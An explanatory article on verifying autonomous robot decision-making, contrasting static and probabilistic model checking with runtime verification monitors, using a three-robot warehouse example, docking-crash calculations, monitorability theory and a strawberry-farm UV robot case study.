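# Runtime Verification and Static Model Checking for Autonomous Decision-Making

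## What do model checking and runtime verification each examine?

Model checking and runtime verification both check whether a computer system meets a requirement written in mathematical logic. Model checking examines a model of the system, normally before deployment. A program called a model checker explores every situation the model can reach and looks for one that breaks the requirement. In runtime verification, a program called a monitor observes the system as it runs and checks that one execution against the requirement.

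Model checking and runtime verification are both formal methods, which are mathematically based techniques for specifying and verifying software. Engineers apply them to autonomous machines because trials and simulations cover only the cases somebody thought to try. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) surveyed this work and concluded that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that an autonomous robot behaves correctly. The projects they surveyed include pilotless aircraft, surgical robots, driverless cars and a domestic care robot.

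### Decisions and motion

The software of an autonomous robot usually has two layers. The upper layer decides which goal to pursue next and which action to take towards it. The lower layer turns a decision such as "move to the pick-up station" into steering and speed. Yang (2023), in *Verifiably Safe Decision-Making for Autonomous Systems*, describes the upper layer as a discrete controller and the lower one as a continuous controller. A discrete controller chooses among a limited number of options in a limited number of situations, so a computer may be able to examine them all. Position and speed vary continuously, so they need different mathematics.

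A proof about decisions therefore does not cover a wheel that slips on a wet floor. Because nobody can guarantee how the real world will behave, Yang counts a decision component as safe if, given its beliefs and goals, it never deliberately pursues unsafe behaviour.

### Three robots in a warehouse

One example from Yang and Holvoet's *vGOAL* illustrates all the basic terms. Three mobile robots, A1, A2 and A3, carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station. The floor is divided into nine areas. P2 is the drop-off station, P3 and P4 are the pick-up stations, P5 is a waiting point for the chargers, and P6, P7 and P8 are the chargers. P9 represents the unsafe places, and P1 represents everywhere else. Each robot has four actions: pick, drop, charge and move.

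Any of these actions can fail. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) analyses a version in which a robot survives a failed pick or drop, but a failed charge puts it out of service. A failed move results in either a docking error, which the robot survives, or a navigation error, which crashes it.

A **state** is one complete assignment of values to everything the model tracks. In the warehouse model, it includes each robot's beliefs (stored facts such as its position and battery level) and current goal. In the initial state, the robots are docked at P6, P7 and P8 with their batteries at level 1, and a fourth software agent records which places are free and which are reserved. The state doesn't include exact coordinates or speeds, so analysis of this model cannot detect problems that depend on them.

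The **state space** is the set of states the model can reach from its initial states. It grows from 1,799 states when each robot makes one delivery, all from P3, to 45,743 when each makes three from a mix of the two stations. The analysis time grows from under two minutes to over seven hours.

A **transition system** adds the possible steps. It has a set of states S, a set of actions Act and a relation → ⊆ S × Act × S that lists which states each action can lead to from a given state. It also marks some states as initial and labels each state with the basic facts that hold there. When A1 sets off for P3, one arrow leads to a state with A1 at P3 and another to a state in which A1 has crashed. The arrows don't show which outcome is more likely.

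A **Markov chain** (discrete-time Markov chain, or DTMC) supplies that information. It assigns a probability P(s, s′) to every pair of states, and the probabilities of all steps out of a state add up to 1. If A1 and A2 move in the same step and each independently succeeds with probability 0.9, both arrive with probability 0.81, only A1 with 0.09, only A2 with 0.09, and neither with 0.01.

A Markov chain cannot leave a choice open. If the rules allow A1 to head for either P3 or P4, the chain must have a probability for each option, even if there is no reason to prefer one number to another. In Yang and Holvoet's translation, an action without a stated probability gets the weight 1, and the program then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so two such options each get a probability of one half. A **Markov decision process** (MDP) keeps the choice open. An action is selected first, and that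 action then determines the probabilities of the next state. An analyst can then compute the result under the best or worst choices.

All of these are models. A running system instead produces a **trace**, the finite sequence of states or events observed so far in one execution. The trace of a morning's work might begin with A1 leaving P6, arriving at P3 and picking up a workpiece.

### Stating what the robots must do

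An **invariant** is a condition that must hold in every state. The warehouse has two for each robot: its battery must be at one of the two acceptable levels, and the robot must not be at P9. Checking either one requires only a single state.

Invariants are the simplest **safety properties**, which require that something bad never happens. "No robot drops a workpiece that it has not picked up" is also a safety property, but it concerns the order of events, so a snapshot of positions and batteries is not enough to check it. Every violation of a safety property shows up in some finite trace. A **liveness property** requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that A1 delivers its workpiece. A finite trace alone cannot show a violation of this property, because the delivery might still come later.

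Temporal logics make such sentences precise enough for a computer. Three of them recur in this field:

- Linear temporal logic (LTL) states requirements over single paths. "Whenever A1 picks up a workpiece, it later drops it" becomes G(pick → F drop), where G means "at every point from now on" and F means "at some point from now on". The system satisfies the formula if every path does.
- Computation tree logic (CTL) states requirements over branching futures. "Wherever the robots have got to, there is still some way to finish all deliveries" becomes AG EF finished. A means "on all paths" and E means "on at least one path". LTL cannot express this requirement, since it concerns what remains possible and not what happens along one path.
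- Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts a bound on the probability of a set of paths. "The robots finish all deliveries with probability at least 0.99" becomes P≥0.99 [F finished].

Some requirements can be written in more than one logic. Yang and Holvoet wrote the two warehouse invariants as AG safety for NuSMV, a model checker for CTL, and as P≥1 [G safety] for Storm, a probabilistic model checker.

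### Where the two methods came from

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, devised model checking in the early 1980s. They wanted to check programs with several parts running at once, where errors depend on a particular order of events that a tester may never hit. Two decades later, researchers applied model checking to agent programs, which choose actions based on stored beliefs and goals, in work published in 2003 on the language AgentSpeak.

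Runtime verification is newer than model checking as a named field. It grew out of a workshop that began in 2001 and became a yearly conference in 2010, according to Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019) in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, a report from a European research network. They describe it as a lightweight but rigorous method that covers few executions in exchange for precise information about the one that took place. They explain that model checking did not make it redundant because state spaces grow so quickly that model checkers often handle only parts or simplified versions of a system, the finished program may differ from its model, and some information exists only once the program runs.

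### One decision generator, two ways of checking it

*Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (Yang and Holvoet, 2022) compares the two methods for one kind of robot software. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used collection of libraries and tools for building robots. It has well-developed packages for navigation and object handling but leaves decision-making largely to the developer. Yang and Holvoet proposed adding a decision-making component based on GOAL, an agent programming language that derives each decision from logical rules during execution instead of choosing from prepared plans.

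Their static and runtime methods use the same decision generator and specification language. In both, a user writes the rules that apply to the whole system, such as background knowledge and the conditions under which an action is available. The user also supplies the facts about individual robots for static checking, but at runtime a processing module converts sensor readings into logical facts such as "A1 is at P3".

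The static method then applies the generator repeatedly until it has every state on the way from the initial state to the desired one, and passes the result to a PCTL model checker. The runtime method generates one decision and the state that follows, then checks whether the facts derived for that state include every safety requirement. Yang and Holvoet expected this check to take constant time, however many states the full model has. Because the runtime method checks only one state ahead, it can prevent A1 from being sent to P9, but it cannot show that A1 will ever finish its delivery, or with what probability.

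They also foresaw two difficulties on the runtime side. A single component makes decisions for all the robots one at a time, which could delay a large fleet. The designer must also choose how much detail to put into a decision, because too much makes the component process more data than it needs and too little gives it insufficient control over the robots.

The paper was a research preview with no performance figures. Yang and Holvoet tried an early version of the static method on two example programs supplied with GOAL, and reported only that initial tests matched their expectation that the runtime method would be more efficient. They had not yet run the planned trial with three robots.

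Their later papers carried it out with vGOAL, a specification language derived from GOAL, but timed the two methods in separate experiments. The model-checking results are the 2024 warehouse figures and those in *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2025), which compared a faster way of generating the model with the original one in 30 scenarios with one to three robots. For runtime verification, *Enhancing Confidence of the vGOAL Interpreter Using SAT Solving* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) reported three runs of six to eight minutes: one without errors, one in which an action failed harmlessly and one in which a robot broke down. The robots behaved safely in all three, and a whole decision on new sensor data, including the safety check, took roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The three runs show that the component works on real robots, but they are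 too few to show how often it would fail.

*Bridging the Semantic Gap in vGOAL for Verifiable Autonomous Decision-Making* (Yang and Holvoet, 2025) qualifies the word "same" in the 2022 comparison. It reports that the pair's two tools shared the code for updating a single robot but differed in when they treated the whole system as having reached its next state. The runtime component moved on as soon as one robot finished its action, whereas the model checker waited for all of them, so the model checker was examining a different system from the one in operation. In the paper's example, two robots take different routes to a destination that admits them first come, first served, with Robot1 taking priority if both ask at once. Robot1 always goes first in the model because both robots always complete their first leg together, but on the warehouse floor Robot2 goes first whenever it is quicker.

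Yang and Holvoet closed the gap by making the runtime component wait too, because removing the wait from the model would have enlarged the state space exponentially. Waiting takes longer when one robot has a long way to go, so they broke long moves into short ones on a finer map. By their calculation, this cut the time spent on moves by about a third, while the model grew from 1,186 to 2,635 states and the time to check it rose from 41 to 219 seconds. The reduction is relative to the coarse map with waiting, so it does not show whether the repaired system is faster or slower than the original, which did not wait.

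### Four checks that are easy to confuse

"Checking the robots at runtime" can mean several very different things, as a faulty rule in the warehouse shows. Suppose a robot may leave a station only when its next station is free. A1 has just dropped a workpiece at P2 and needs to return to P3, but A2 is at P3 with a workpiece and needs to go to P2, so neither can move again.

| Check | What it examines | Result for the blocked robots |
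|---|---|---|
| Current state | One state, against the invariants | Pass: both robots are in safe places with acceptable batteries |
| Trace so far | The sequence of states or events up to now | Pass: every drop came after a pick |
| Possible futures from here | Every path of the model that begins in the current state | Fail: no path completes the deliveries |
| All futures from the start | Every path of the model that begins in an initial state | Fail before deployment, if the model contains the faulty rule |

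The runtime method in the 2022 comparison checks single states. Runtime verification in the broader sense used by Ahrendt and colleagues analyses a trace, so it can also check requirements about order. The difference narrows if the designer adds history to the state. For example, if the state records whether A1 is carrying a workpiece, checking the state and the proposed action is enough to stop A1 from dropping something it never picked up.

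Checking possible futures requires a model, because sensors record only what has already happened. A check from the current state covers fewer paths than a check from the start, so passing it proves less. If A1 and A2 are already past the point where they could block each other, the check passes today, but that doesn't show whether they could block each other in tomorrow's run. A check from the start covers only the states that can be reached under the rules. If someone pushes A3 to a spot it could never have reached under those rules, the earlier proof does not apply to its new state.

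Traces and futures are the hardest pair to distinguish because a monitor's verdict can refer to the future. In one standard scheme that Ahrendt and colleagues describe, the monitor returns "true" if all infinite continuations of the trace satisfy the requirement, "false" if none does, and "don't know" otherwise. These continuations include sequences that the robots could never produce. For the requirement "A2 eventually drops its workpiece", the verdict on the blocked robots remains "don't know" because a sequence in which A2 drives off is conceivable.

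If the monitor also has a model and considers only the continuations that the model allows, the verdict changes to "false", and the monitor is now checking possible futures. Ahrendt and colleagues point out that when the trace is still empty, the monitor must consider every run of the system, which is the model-checking problem. The "false" verdict depends on the model being right. It would be wrong if, for example, a warehouse worker wheeled A1 out of the way and A2 then made its delivery.

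## What does probabilistic model checking prove, and under what assumptions?

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability of a behaviour in a Markov chain or Markov decision process, or the expected amount of a resource, such as time or energy, that the behaviour uses. The result covers every path in the model, but it holds for a real robot only if the model describes the robot and its surroundings correctly.

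### From a model to a probability

Suppose a robot is docking at a charger. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90, crashes the system with probability 0.02, and fails harmlessly with probability 0.08, in which case the robot tries again. An engineer wants to know how likely the system is to crash eventually.

She builds the model, a Markov chain with three states: trying, docked and crashed. Every attempt is one step out of "trying". The other two states lead only back to themselves, because nothing more happens once they are reached. She then labels the states with the facts the property uses, here just "crashed", and writes the query P=? [F crashed], which returns the probability of eventually crashing. To get a yes or no instead, she can set a limit, as in P≤0.03 [F crashed].

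The model checker next looks for states where the probability of reaching "crashed" is exactly 0 or 1. The probability is 1 in "crashed" itself. A search backwards along the arrows from "crashed" reaches "trying" but not "docked", so the probability is 0 in "docked". The search ignores the numbers on the arrows. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* that finding these states first can reduce rounding errors and save time later.

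For each remaining state, the model checker sets up a linear equation. Only "trying" remains, and its unknown probability x satisfies

x = 0.02 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × x.

The three terms stand for a crash, a successful docking and a retry, which returns the robot to the same state. The solution is x = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2%. A model with a million undecided states produces a million equations of the same kind.

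If the property limits the number of steps, a short recursion replaces the equations. The probability of a crash within one attempt is 0.02. Within two attempts it is 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0216, and within three it is already 0.0217.

PCTL formulas can also contain other PCTL formulas. For example, an engineer might require that whenever the battery is low, the robot will dock with probability at least 0.97. The model checker starts with the innermost formula, marks the states where it holds, and then treats that mark as another label. According to *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009), this procedure decides formulas of any complexity on a finite Markov chain exactly and in finite time.

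The docking chain also has a liveness property, since the robot eventually docks or crashes with probability 1. The probability that it eventually docks is 0.90/0.92, about 97.8%. A check of the same property without probabilities would fail because the model contains a path on which the robot retries forever. The Markov chain includes that path but assigns it probability 0.

### The best and worst choices

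In a Markov decision process, the probability of a crash may depend on which actions the robot or its surroundings choose. Forejt and colleagues write that a designer may leave a choice open in a model because they don't know how the environment behaves, in what order parallel components will act, or how some unfinished part of the system will work. A rule that selects an action in every situation, variously called a strategy, a policy or an adversary, turns the process into a Markov chain.

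The model checker computes the minimum and maximum probability over all strategies. A formula with an upper limit, such as P≤0.03 [F crashed], holds only if the probability stays within the limit under every strategy, so the checker compares the maximum with the limit. For a formula with a lower limit, it compares the minimum.

One of Forejt and colleagues' examples is a system that can carry out a task by a safe or a risky procedure. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3, restarts with 0.6 and fails for good with 0.1. The risky one succeeds or fails with probability 0.5 each. The maximum probability of success satisfies

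x = max(0.3 + 0.6x, 0.5),

which gives 0.75, and the system achieves it by always choosing the safe procedure. The minimum is 0.5, from always choosing the risky one.

A Markov chain that treated the choice as a coin toss, as Yang and Holvoet's translation would, gives about 0.57. The system could do as badly as 0.5 or as well as 0.75, but that single figure doesn't show this range. The warehouse invariants don't have this problem because they must hold with probability 1, which depends only on which states the robots can reach.

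A strategy may choose actions at random or use the whole history, so there are infinitely many strategies. For the probability of reaching a target, though, the model checker only has to consider strategies that always take the same action in the same state. If there is a deadline, the best action can also depend on how much time is left. *Probabilistic Model Checking: Advances and Applications*, a tutorial chapter by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, gives the example of a robot on a grid. With two moves left, the robot heads east from a certain square, because that route reaches the goal with probability 0.9. With one move left, it heads west from the same square, because the eastern route takes too long.

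### What an engineer learns before deployment

Kwiatkowska and Parker regard exhaustive analysis as a key strength of probabilistic model checking compared with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability from random runs. The advantage is clearest for Markov decision processes, because someone must decide how to resolve the model's nondeterministic choices before simulating it, and the runs may never include the worst combination.

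Exhaustive analysis can also correct calculations done by hand. The tutorial by Kwiatkowska and colleagues describes a technique for getting reliable results from unreliable circuits by running many copies of a unit in parallel. An earlier mathematical treatment contained an error that could make the circuits look more or less reliable than they were, and an analysis with PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, exposed it.

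When a property fails, a counterexample shows the engineer why. One bad path is often enough in ordinary model checking, but showing that a probability limit is broken usually takes several. *The COMICS Tool* (2012) presents software for finding small counterexamples in Markov chains, and it requires the paths' combined probability to reach the limit. Suppose the docking robot's probability of crashing must be below 0.021. A crash on the first attempt has probability 0.0200, which is within the limit, but a crash after one retry adds 0.0016, and the total of 0.0216 breaks it. These figures also show that forbidding retries would hardly reduce the risk, since almost all of it comes from the first attempt.

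She can compare policies in the same way. If the robot could also dock slowly, with probabilities of 0.80 for success, 0.19 for a retry and 0.01 for a crash, the eventual crash probability would fall from 2.2% to 1.2%, but the average number of attempts would rise from 1.09 to 1.23. The model checker can also search for the best policy and return it as a controller for the robot.

### Where the guarantee can fail

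Suppose that the real robot succeeds with probability 0.90, retries with probability 0.06 and crashes with probability 0.04. Its probability of eventually crashing is 0.04/0.94, or about 4.3%. The robot therefore violates a 3% limit that the model satisfies, and the proof, though exact for the model, is wrong for the robot. Recording only the share of successful attempts would not have revealed the difference, because it is 90% in both cases. In their tutorial, Kwiatkowska and colleagues call it a fundamental issue that results are only as reliable as the model, especially when it contains probabilities and times that are hard to measure.

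Even if the probabilities are right for the first attempt, the abstraction may be wrong. The docking chain assumes that a retry has the same outcome probabilities as a first attempt. If a failed attempt leaves the robot at an awkward angle, later attempts might succeed with probability 0.80, need another retry with probability 0.14 and crash with probability 0.06. The eventual crash probability would then be about 2.6%, and the model would need a separate "retrying" state to reproduce it. Timing also matters, as the mismatch between the vGOAL model and the running system showed. Designers also have to divide continuous quantities such as position into a finite number of regions, because the equations for a continuous state space involve integrals and are much harder to solve.

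Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between a design-time model of the environment and the real world. He considers the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying an autonomous system. A Markov decision process covers only the events its designer included, though it can cover them in every order. If the docking model has no state in which a pallet blocks the charger, the 2.2% does not include collisions with pallets. Luckcuck adds that static checks of a system's decisions assume its sensors are correct. Monitors can test some of these assumptions during operation.

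A wrong property is harder to notice, because the model checker will verify it without a warning. A robot that never tries to dock has a crash probability of 0, so it satisfies P≤0.03 [F crashed]. To rule this robot out, the engineer must also require a minimum probability of docking. Luckcuck compares the skill of choosing properties and a level of detail to the skill of writing good tests or simulations.

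Finally, the software has to solve the equations correctly. For Markov decision processes, Forejt and colleagues explain that linear programming gives exact answers but does not scale to models of practical size. Many tools therefore use value iteration, which starts with a probability of 0 in the undecided states and repeatedly recalculates all the values, usually until no value changes by more than a small threshold.

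That test does not guarantee an error below the threshold. In the example with the safe and risky procedures, Forejt and colleagues set the threshold at 0.001, and the calculation stopped after 23 rounds with 0.74849 for the initial state. The exact answer is 0.75, so the error was about 0.0015. Values that start at 0 approach the answer from below, so if the target is a crash, stopping too early makes the system look safer than it is. Solvers that also approach the answer from above can guarantee their precision, because the true value lies between the two sequences.

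### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

When engineers cannot measure a probability precisely, they can put a range into the model instead. This makes it an interval Markov model, the simplest kind of uncertain or robust Markov model. The model checker then computes the lowest and highest answers possible within the ranges. *Probabilistic Model Checking: Applications and Trends* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), a survey of the field, describes robust models as a way to represent uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge, for instance when engineers derive a model from data.

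Suppose that on each attempt the docking robot crashes with a probability between 0.02 and 0.04, succeeds with a probability between 0.88 and 0.92, and otherwise retries. The probability of an eventual crash then lies between 2.1% and 4.3%. This covers both sets of figures used above. If the limit is 3%, the engineer can't tell whether the robot meets it, because 3% falls inside the range.

*Robust Model Checking with Imprecise Markov Reward Models* (2021) gives an example with a wider margin. It models an unreliable communication channel as an ordinary Markov chain, where the probability of losing a message within seven steps is 0.190 and the requirement allows 0.25. If the model used ranges instead of exact probabilities, the requirement would still hold if the highest possible value of that probability stayed below 0.25.

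Narrow ranges take a lot of data. If a robot crashes 20 times in 1,000 docking attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the crash probability runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Halving its width takes roughly four times as many attempts. The proof also assumes that the true values lie inside the ranges, which a 95% interval does not guarantee.

The calculation takes more computation because the model checker must find the worst-case probabilities for every state and action in each round. Simple intervals add a modest amount of work, but more complicated descriptions of the uncertainty can make the calculation much harder.

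The result may also be too pessimistic. The usual methods let the imaginary opponent choose separately in each state. A heavy load might make a robot more likely to skid at a bend but less likely to drift off course at the charger. The opponent can assume a heavy load at the bend and a light one at the charger, even though the robot carries the same load past both.

Parametric model checking avoids this by keeping the unknown quantity as a symbol. For the docking robot with crash probability c and success probability d, it returns the formula c/(c + d). The tutorial by Kwiatkowska and colleagues derives a formula for a robot on a grid with two unknown probabilities, p and q. The probability that the robot reaches its second goal before its first is

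(25pq + 40p − 10q − 24) / (40p − 34),

or about 0.89 when p is 0.05 and q is 0.75. An engineer can read off how sensitive the result is to each unknown, and a running system can insert new measurements.

### A light-treatment robot on a strawberry farm

In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) used probabilistic model checking early in the design of a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light against powdery mildew. The robot drives along the rows at night, and its light harms human eyes. According to an earlier hazard analysis, the riskiest moment is the transition between rows, when a person may approach from the side and the robot may detect them too late.

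The Markov chain combines three state machines, one each for the person, the robot and the object detection system. The person can be out of range, in a green zone more than 7 metres from the robot, in a yellow zone between 3 and 7 metres away, or in a red zone within 3 metres. The robot alternates between driving along a row and changing rows, and spends about ten times as long driving along rows as changing them. It pauses if the detection system detects someone in the green or yellow zone.

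Adam and colleagues considered three kinds of people, each with an assumed probability of coming closer:

| Person | Approaches the robot | Moves into the yellow zone | Moves into the red zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately approaching | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Less aware of the risk | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Aware of the risk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

They also compared three detection systems. The best finds a person with probability 0.99 in both outer zones. The normal one does so with probability 0.4 in the green zone and 0.7 in the yellow zone, and the third does not work at all. They drew the state machines in RoboChart, a graphical language for robot software, and a companion tool translated them into a PRISM model.

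The first property is the probability that, at a given time step, the person is in the red zone while the robot is changing rows, which Adam and colleagues counted as an injury. The second is that the model never deadlocks, meaning it never reaches a state with no outgoing transitions. PRISM confirmed the second property, which makes a mistake in the state machines less likely but doesn't test the probabilities.

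The injury probability was above 0.1 without a working detector and above 0.01 with the normal one. Adam and colleagues estimated that the normal detector reduced risk by a factor of 10 and the best detector by a factor of 100. These reductions correspond to safety integrity levels 1 and 2, which industrial standards use to grade safety functions. People's awareness also reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level. This result is useful to a company choosing between a better sensor and a better warning system, when it may not yet have a finished robot to test.

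The absolute figures are less reliable than the ranking of the detectors. Adam and colleagues assumed the probabilities for people and sensors rather than measuring them in the field. In their model, the chance of detection depends only on the zone, so a person the sensor has just missed is as likely to be detected next time as anyone else in the same zone. If foliage is hiding that person, the sensor may keep missing them, and the hundredfold reduction would be too optimistic.

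Counting every entry into the red zone as an injury errs on the side of caution, but the property's time limit can understate the risk over a whole night because it covers only one step. The probability of at least one dangerous encounter during the night is at least as high as the one-step risk and may be much higher. Adam and colleagues plan to verify the detector's performance and monitor the injury property during operation.

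### Use in practice

In a 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues sorted about 400 publications on applications of PRISM. Early work dealt mainly with randomised algorithms and communication protocols. One analysis of Bluetooth used Markov chains with more than 10 billion states, which was possible because their structure was regular. In safety engineering, researchers have checked two airbag designs against the relevant standards and traced the causes of the violations. Engineers at the industrial company ABB have estimated the reliability of a control system with more than 100 components.

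PRISM's developers wrote the survey and chose examples where the method had proved valuable. Their count therefore shows which fields researchers have worked in, but not how many companies use the method or how many attempts failed.

According to the survey, robotics researchers have clearly shifted from checking a finished controller to generating one from a Markov decision process and a formal statement of the task. One long-term project put mobile robots into offices and care homes, where their control software repeated the analysis as the map of the building changed. In another project, underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors did better with generated policies than with the existing hand-designed ones in a real-world trial, a comparison that does not depend on the model being right.

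## What can a monitor conclude from one execution?

A monitor reads only the execution trace, so it can work without a model of the robot or its surroundings. But the trace is finite, while LTL formulas describe infinite executions. The monitor therefore needs a rule for what the beginning of an execution proves about the whole execution.

### Three verdicts

The verdicts "true", "false" and "don't know", applied earlier to the blocked robots, follow such a rule. The monitor reports "true" or "false" only if every infinite continuation of the trace gives that result, and otherwise reports "don't know". *Monitoring of real-time properties* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2006) defined these verdicts for LTL and called the third one "inconclusive". A trace with the verdict "true" is called a good prefix of the formula, and one with the verdict "false" is called a bad prefix.

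A monitor with only two verdicts, true and false, would have to report "true" for "A1 never enters the blocked zone" as long as A1 stays outside, even though A1 might enter one step later. Leucker and Schallhart (2008) call such results misleading in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*. They say a good monitor must not decide while both outcomes are still possible, and must decide as soon as only one remains.

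### Building the monitor from two automata

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) gives a procedure for building such a monitor from any LTL formula. The procedure uses two automata, which are diagrams of states joined by arrows, with an observation on each arrow. One automaton accepts exactly the infinite executions that satisfy the formula, and the other accepts exactly those that violate it. Both are Büchi automata, which accept an infinite execution if some path matching its observations visits a marked state infinitely often.

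For "A1 never enters the blocked zone", or G ¬blocked, the first automaton has a single marked state. That state has an arrow back to itself for every observation in which A1 is outside the zone, and no arrow for observations in which A1 is inside. The automaton for the negation, F blocked, starts in an unmarked state and stays there while A1 is outside. When A1 enters the zone, the automaton moves to a marked state and stays there whatever happens next.

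The procedure then checks each state of both automata and discards it if no accepted infinite execution starts there. All three states in the example pass. This step matters for requirements that contain a hidden contradiction, such as "three steps from now, A1 is at P3 and not at P3". The automaton for that requirement may pass through several states before reaching the contradiction, but none of them leads to an accepted execution. The monitor therefore reports "false" immediately, while some other monitoring techniques report it only at the fourth observation, as Leucker and Schallhart point out.

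During operation, both automata read the trace. If the automaton for the requirement has no possible states left, no continuation can satisfy the requirement and the verdict is "false". If the automaton for the negation has none left, no continuation can violate the requirement and the verdict is "true". While both still have possible states, the verdict is "inconclusive".

The last step merges the pair into one deterministic machine with a verdict for each state, then reduces it to the smallest machine that gives the same verdicts. For the blocked zone, this machine has two states, "inconclusive" and "false". A verdict of "true" or "false" is final, because every continuation of a good prefix is also good, and the same holds for bad prefixes. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* calls the corresponding states trap states.

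A monitor's size can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula, because translating the formula into a Büchi automaton can make it exponentially larger, and making the automaton deterministic can do so again. In practice, monitors are usually far smaller. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011) built monitors for 97 formulas from a published collection of common software requirements. Of these monitors, 54 could reach a verdict, and their state counts were in the same range as the lengths of their formulas.

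When a log covers several robots, the order of its events may be meaningless. If A1 docks at P6 and A2 docks at P7 at almost the same moment, either event may come first in the log. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes monitors that give the same verdict for both orders when the actions are independent. In the worst case, the size of these monitors grows faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials.

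### Three requirements on one trace

The table shows the verdicts on three requirements as a trace grows. A response here means the robot confirms a delivery to whoever requested it.

| Step | Observation | A1 never enters the blocked zone | A1 eventually delivers | Every request eventually gets a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request arrives | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
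| 2 | A1 picks up a workpiece | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 3 | A1 delivers it and confirms | Inconclusive | True | Inconclusive |
| 4 | A second request arrives | Inconclusive | True | Inconclusive |
| 5 | A1 enters the blocked zone | False | True | Inconclusive |

The first requirement is a safety property, so the monitor can report a violation but never a final success. One delivery permanently satisfies "eventually delivers", but no delay, however long, proves a violation. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (Rucco, Tesei and Merelli, 2019) states that only liveness properties with a time limit can be checked at runtime. That is too strict for "eventually delivers", since a monitor can confirm it without a time limit.

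A monitor can never reach a verdict on the third requirement, G(request → F response). Leucker and Schallhart explain why with a formula of the same form. An open request might still get its response in the next step, so no finite trace proves a violation. No finite trace proves success either, because even if every request so far has had a response, a new one might arrive and stay open forever. The warehouse rule "whenever A1 picks up a workpiece, it later drops it" has the same form, so a monitor cannot decide it, although a model checker can.

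### Monitorability

A formula is **monitorable** if every finite trace has some finite continuation that leads to the verdict "true" or "false". Bauer and colleagues call a trace with no such continuation an ugly prefix. The request requirement is not monitorable, because every finite trace is an ugly prefix for it. A monitor can stop once it has read an ugly prefix, because its verdict will always be "inconclusive".

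A prefix with an inconclusive verdict isn't necessarily ugly. *Four-valued monitorability of $\omega$-regular languages* (2020) gives the example p U q, where U means "until". Suppose A1 must wait until it has permission to leave. While A1 waits without permission, the verdict is inconclusive, but it becomes "true" if permission arrives and "false" if A1 leaves first.

An engineer can test whether a formula is monitorable by building its monitor and checking that every state has a path to a verdict. *Monitorability of $\omega$-regular languages* (2010) shows that this test always works, but it has the same doubly exponential worst case as building the monitor. The test is worth running before deploying a monitor, because 43 of the 97 formulas in the 2011 experiment produced a monitor with only one state, which reported "inconclusive" forever. Monitors therefore often cannot decide requirements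 that engineers commonly write.

All safety properties are monitorable, and so are requirements that a finite trace can always confirm when they hold, such as "eventually delivers". Some other formulas are monitorable too, including this example from Bauer and colleagues, adapted to a warehouse: "A1 waits or drives until it docks, or else it waits forever". The verdict becomes "true" if A1 docks and "false" if it crashes before docking. A1 satisfies the requirement if it waits forever and violates it if it drives around forever, but the verdict stays "inconclusive" in both cases. An execution that never produces the verdict "false" satisfies a safety property, but as this example shows, it may violate other monitorable formulas.

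A monitor can give more information if it also reports whether the requirement is met so far. Leucker and Schallhart describe a version with four verdicts, which splits "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". For the request requirement, it reports "presumably false" while a request is open and "presumably true" when none is. These verdicts are useful to a warehouse operator, but they can alternate indefinitely and never prove anything about the whole execution.

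### Adding a deadline

A deadline makes the request requirement checkable. "Every request gets a response within three steps" becomes

G(request → (response ∨ X response ∨ XX response ∨ XXX response)),

where X means "at the next step". If a request arrives at step 1 and no response has come by the end of step 4, every continuation violates the formula and the verdict is "false". The deadline has turned the requirement into a safety property.

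If one response settles all open requests, the monitor only has to count the steps since the oldest open request arrived. It needs five states: no open request, three for the age of the oldest open request, and "false". It can never report "true", because the robots might miss a later deadline. If it hasn't reported "false", that shows only that the robots have met every deadline so far.

If each response belongs to a particular request, the monitor has to track each request separately. Leucker and Schallhart make the same point about files, where closing one file must not count as closing another. In the warehouse, the monitor would keep a record of every workpiece a robot is carrying, so its memory use would grow with the number of open tasks.

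A monitor needs a clock to check deadlines given in seconds. Bauer and colleagues extended their three verdicts to timed LTL, in which every event has a time stamp. A practical monitor must also run when a deadline passes, because one that runs only when an event arrives will detect a missing response late. Running the monitor on the robot's own computer can slow the robot's software and change the timing under test. Leucker and Schallhart see dedicated monitoring hardware as the only simple way to avoid this.

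Someone also has to choose the deadline. If it is 60 seconds, a response after 61 seconds counts as a violation, although the original requirement would accept it. A long deadline avoids such alarms but delays the report of a robot that has stopped for good.

### Does checking one state take constant time?

A deterministic monitor looks up one table entry per observation, however long the trace is. Yang and Holvoet expected a similar check to take constant time. With three robots and two invariants each, it looks up six facts, whether the full model has 1,799 states or 45,743. Their claim therefore holds as the state space grows, but the number of lookups still increases with the number of robots and requirements.

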